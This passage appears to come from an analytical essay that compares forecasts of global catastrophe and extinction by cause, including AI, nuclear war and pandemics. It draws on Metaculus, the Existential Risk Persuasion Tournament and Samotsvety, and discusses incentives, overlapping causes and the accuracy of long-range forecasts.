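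The extinction chances look too high. Nearly all losses between 95% and 100% of the population leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Rodriguez thought extinction "fairly unlikely" with that many survivors, even after a nuclear winter and biological attacks. Rodriguez put the point where extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Grilo drew straight lines between such guesses, which probably makes the estimated risk rise much too early as deaths increase. This inflates the figure for every cause, so it matters less for ranking the causes.

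Grilo gave nuclear war a small chance of causing extinction even in the lowest range, the 90.4% of futures where it kills less than a tenth of humanity, though many of those futures contain no nuclear war. The lowest range supplies 0.05 percentage points of nuclear war's 0.30% and 0.06 points of nanotechnology's 0.25%. Without it, nanotechnology ranks below synthetic biology.

The result for AI is the most sensitive to the input forecasts. Grilo's inputs imply an AI severity of 75%, higher than any later reading. They are also inconsistent, because the forecasts for AI alone give a 7.2% chance of a loss above 95%, while the questions covering all causes together give only 4.16%. Grilo's total for extinction is 4.26% when calculated from the separate causes and 1.77% from the all-cause questions. With the 2025 forecasts, including the 22% severity, the same method would put the chance of extinction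 from AI at about 0.9%.

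## Whether the comparison shows what forecasters think of AI risk

Metaculus forecasters consider AI about as likely as nuclear war or engineered organisms to cause a global catastrophe, but much more likely to cause a near extinction. In June 2026, AI had a share of 25% and a severity of 30%, while the latest figures for nuclear war, from 2025, were 22% and 5%. This suggests that forecasters see AI as one of several large catastrophic risks, but as the main risk of near extinction.

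Treating the comparison as evidence of what forecasters think of AI risk assumes that people gave sincere and considered answers, that roughly the same people answered each question, and that they could tell the causes apart. Treating the forecasts as evidence about AI itself also assumes that skill at predicting the next year or two extends to 2100.

### Incentives and effort

Linch, the forum user who quoted the half-joking advice to bet against extinction, also argued that forecasters gain nothing by doing well on these questions, get very poor feedback, and are badly calibrated on existential risk. Linch thought one of their own comments had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%, which would mean that many forecasters' opinions weren't very settled. Another heavy user of the site suspected that several people who talked of betting low weren't joking, and cared more about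 feeling smart than about accuracy.

Pablo replies that points awarded in 2100 are worth almost nothing. That answers most of the worry about cheating, but not the worry about carelessness, because such points also give forecasters little reason to answer carefully.

Cheating is also a poor explanation for AI's lead, because someone who always bets against near extinction would give every cause a low severity, including AI. Carelessness is harder to rule out, since people who answer quickly may repeat the most familiar story about each cause.

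The format of a question may matter more than either. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public as part of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). A commenter under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and practised forecasters, but nobody had tested it on them.

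Metaculus shows its forecasts as percentages, which may inflate small figures such as the severity of 5% for nuclear war or 1% for climate change. This probably has little effect on a share of 25%. If percentages do inflate the small figures, AI's lead in severity is even larger than it looks.

### Who answers which question

In 2025, 434 people on Metaculus had forecast AI's share, 272 had forecast nuclear war's, and 77 had forecast natural pandemics'. Even if everyone who answered the nuclear question also answered the AI question, more than a third of the AI forecasters made no forecast for nuclear war. Participation in the severity questions is just as uneven.

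People choose which questions to answer, and those who fear AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. But AI's share fell after early 2025 even as more people answered the question. If fear of AI had mainly attracted the newcomers, the share should have stayed high. The newcomers may still have differed in some other way from the people who answered the nuclear question.

Forecasters also probably have no typical opinion of AI risk. They are so divided over its severity that few of them may hold the median view.

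### Overlapping causes

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills a billion people. One forecaster might attribute the deaths to biotechnology because a pathogen caused them, while another might attribute them to AI because the terrorists couldn't have designed the pathogen themselves. The series' definition of an AI failure mode doesn't settle which attribution is correct. Samotsvety counted such cases more than once. Under the group's rules, a biological weapon that an AI invented and someone used in a third world war would count towards AI, biological weapons and world war.

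These cases may be common. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the institute, lists ways that participants thought AI could kill everyone, including nanobots, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. All three overlap with other causes in the Ragnarök series. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director Ezra Karger said that a war between major powers could also set off a crash programme to improve AI, which could then increase biological risk.

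The overlap could inflate AI's severity relative to other causes. An AI system trying to kill everyone might use a pathogen or nuclear weapons. If forecasters attribute those disasters to AI, the disasters still counted under biotechnology and nuclear war will be less deadly on average. AI's high severity would then partly reflect the deliberate attempt at extinction, regardless of the weapon used.

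Counting the same disaster under two causes would also make the shares add up to more than 100%. In one undated tally, the seven Community Predictions add up to 132%: 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 21% for "other risks", 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. The 2025 figures total about 114%.

Some of the excess could come from futures with several catastrophes. If the causes were independent and the overall probability of a catastrophe were 35%, shares in the same proportions as the tally would add up to about 118%. That could explain all of the excess in 2025, but only a little over half of the excess in the tally. The other 14 points could come from forecasters counting the same catastrophe under two causes, if this happened in about one in seven futures with a catastrophe.

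Another possible explanation is that different people answered different questions and their forecasts are inconsistent with each other. The total alone can't show which explanation is right. Metaculus could find out by asking the same people to divide 100% among the causes, with a separate option for disasters with more than one cause.

### Accuracy over decades

Nobody has tested forecasts made as far ahead as these questions require. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from Metaculus and a similar number from PredictionBook, another hobbyist site. The forecasts were made between a day and ten years before the outcome. On Metaculus, the correlation between the time to the outcome and the Brier score was 0.02, so forecasts made further ahead were barely worse. On any one question, though, people generally became more accurate as the outcome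 approached.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because long-running questions tend to resolve as "no" a little more often, and questions with lopsided outcomes are easier to score well on. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead Metaculus forecasts become no better than chance. The estimates ranged from less than a day to about 5 × 10²⁰ years, depending on the method, so they are no use for judging forecasts about 2100. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for longer-range data and found mostly forecasts of one to ten years, with more at the shorter end.

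There is very little evidence of how accurate Metaculus forecasts are even five years ahead. In one breakdown of Metaculus' record, only eight resolved questions had forecasts from that far ahead. On those questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.278, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. Eight questions are too few to support a conclusion about the accuracy of either.

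A critic calculated that the Community Prediction was close to random on AI questions. Metaculus replied that both aggregates clearly beat naive baselines, and gave Brier scores on 64 yes-or-no AI questions of 0.207 for the Community Prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction. This difference of 0.025 is much larger than the 0.001 difference on questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021. It gives some reason to prefer the track-record figures on AI, which in September 2023 gave AI its largest lead. But the difference comes from short-range questions and is not evidence about whether AI will kill most people by 2100.

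### Near extinction and extinction

The series also seems to clash with Metaculus' own question on human extinction. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* contrasts its two figures for near extinction, 12.16% and 3.66%, with a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100. By October 2025 the extinction forecast was 1%, from about 1,800 people, on the question by jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*

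The 12.16% figure is probably mislabelled, and the 3.66% figure needn't conflict with the extinction forecast, because a near extinction leaves survivors.

Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* (2021) had a forecast of 29% in one reading and 22% in another, both from 44 people. Multiplying the 3.66% chance of near extinction by those figures gives a 0.8% to 1.1% chance of extinction, close to the 1% forecast. The older 0.3% forecast fits less well, since it implies only an 8% chance that near extinction leads to extinction.

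The forecasts for all causes together are roughly consistent, but this may be partly luck, because the middle half of the 44 forecasts behind the 29% reading ranged from 8% to 50%. The match also doesn't confirm AI's share of the total, because the extinction question doesn't distinguish between causes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT is a useful check because it avoided some of Metaculus' problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it had 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions) and 80 experts. In four stages between June and October 2022, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers.

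For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded the participants who best predicted what other experts and superforecasters would forecast. This gave participants a reason to work on questions about 2100, whereas Metaculus' points give forecasters little reason to. But the method rewards matching other people's forecasts, which could all be wrong.

The XPT defined a catastrophe almost exactly as the Ragnarök series does. Its definition of extinction, a population below 5,000, was much stricter than the series' definition of near extinction. The table gives median forecasts for 2100, and the last column shows the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a catastrophe.

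| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

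Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar overstates the difference in extinction risk as "roughly an order of magnitude". The difference is tenfold in the last column, which gives the probability that a catastrophe from each cause would end in extinction.

Eighty-eight superforecasters answered questions on both AI and nuclear weapons, so this reversal is unlikely to come from different people choosing different questions. It supports the view that forecasters consider AI unusually lethal, but not AI's rank as a cause of catastrophe in the Metaculus Predictions. AI ranked ahead of nuclear war there in June 2022, the month the XPT began.

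The superforecasters' figures are also more consistent with each other than the Metaculus shares are. Their forecasts for the four causes in the table, plus 0.05% for non-human causes, total about 8%. When the institute asked separately about a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 9.05%, which leaves about one percentage point for all other causes. This suggests that Metaculus' excess is related to different people answering each question.

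The experts rated AI as more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction, but the AI forecasts came from 30 AI experts and the nuclear forecasts from 13 nuclear experts. Because each group judged its own field, this comparison has the same weakness as the one on Metaculus. Experts from other fields gave the same 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear experts, but their 0.19% chance of nuclear extinction was only about a third of the nuclear experts' figure.

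The experts may also have already been unusually worried about existential risk. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in the subject. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, so some of the disagreement over AI reflects a broader disagreement about how dangerous the world is.

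Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the disagreement materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. People who were especially worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

The superforecasters who were best at predicting others' answers gave AI a 1.82% chance of causing a catastrophe, not far below the 2.13% for all superforecasters. But they gave it only a 0.088% chance of causing extinction, which implies a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. That weakens the case that AI catastrophes would be exceptionally lethal, though the estimates come from only 16 people. Superforecasters' advantage in this kind of scoring also came from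 predicting one another, which they may do well because they are a small group who often talk.

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

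The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they were also closer to the truth about AI risk. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk.

In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, compared with the 0.225% they had forecast without that condition. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' low figures for AI thus depended partly on expecting it to develop slowly, and their 2022 forecasts are a poor guide to what they would think now.

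Forecasts that stop at 2100 also miss some agreement about the longer term. In a later project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, about 11 people on each side of the debate spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Someone who gives a low forecast for 2100 can therefore still think AI is very dangerous but expect the danger later.

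The probabilities also don't show which risk people would work on first. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest amount, even though superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely.

### A threshold of a million deaths

The ranking changes again if the threshold is much lower. In 2024 seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Metaculus's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 800 times as many deaths, though over up to five years.

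| Cause | Over a million deaths in a year, within ten years (Samotsvety, 2024) | Global catastrophe by 2100 (Metaculus, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 7.7% (nuclear only) |
| Natural pandemics | 22% | 3.2% |
| Unlisted causes | 21% | 7.2% |
| AI | 10% | 9.8% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 3.5% (includes geoengineering) |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 8.0% (all biotechnology) |

Natural pandemics rise from last place on Metaculus to a close second because of the historical record. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that would qualify, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS, and that count alone would imply about a 34% chance per decade. None of the four came close to killing a tenth of humanity. Engineered organisms fall in the ranking because past attacks have been small, though future ones might not be.

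AI drops from first place to fourth. The shorter period probably accounts for some of this, since forecasters who expect dangerous AI in the 2040s would include it in a forecast to 2100 but not in a ten-year one. The categories also differ, most obviously because Samotsvety's war category covers every kind of war.

The Samotsvety forecasters disagreed about AI as much as people on Metaculus do, with estimates from 1% to 40%. One of them gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% overall. The 70% included wars fought with AI, so some of those deaths would also count under war.
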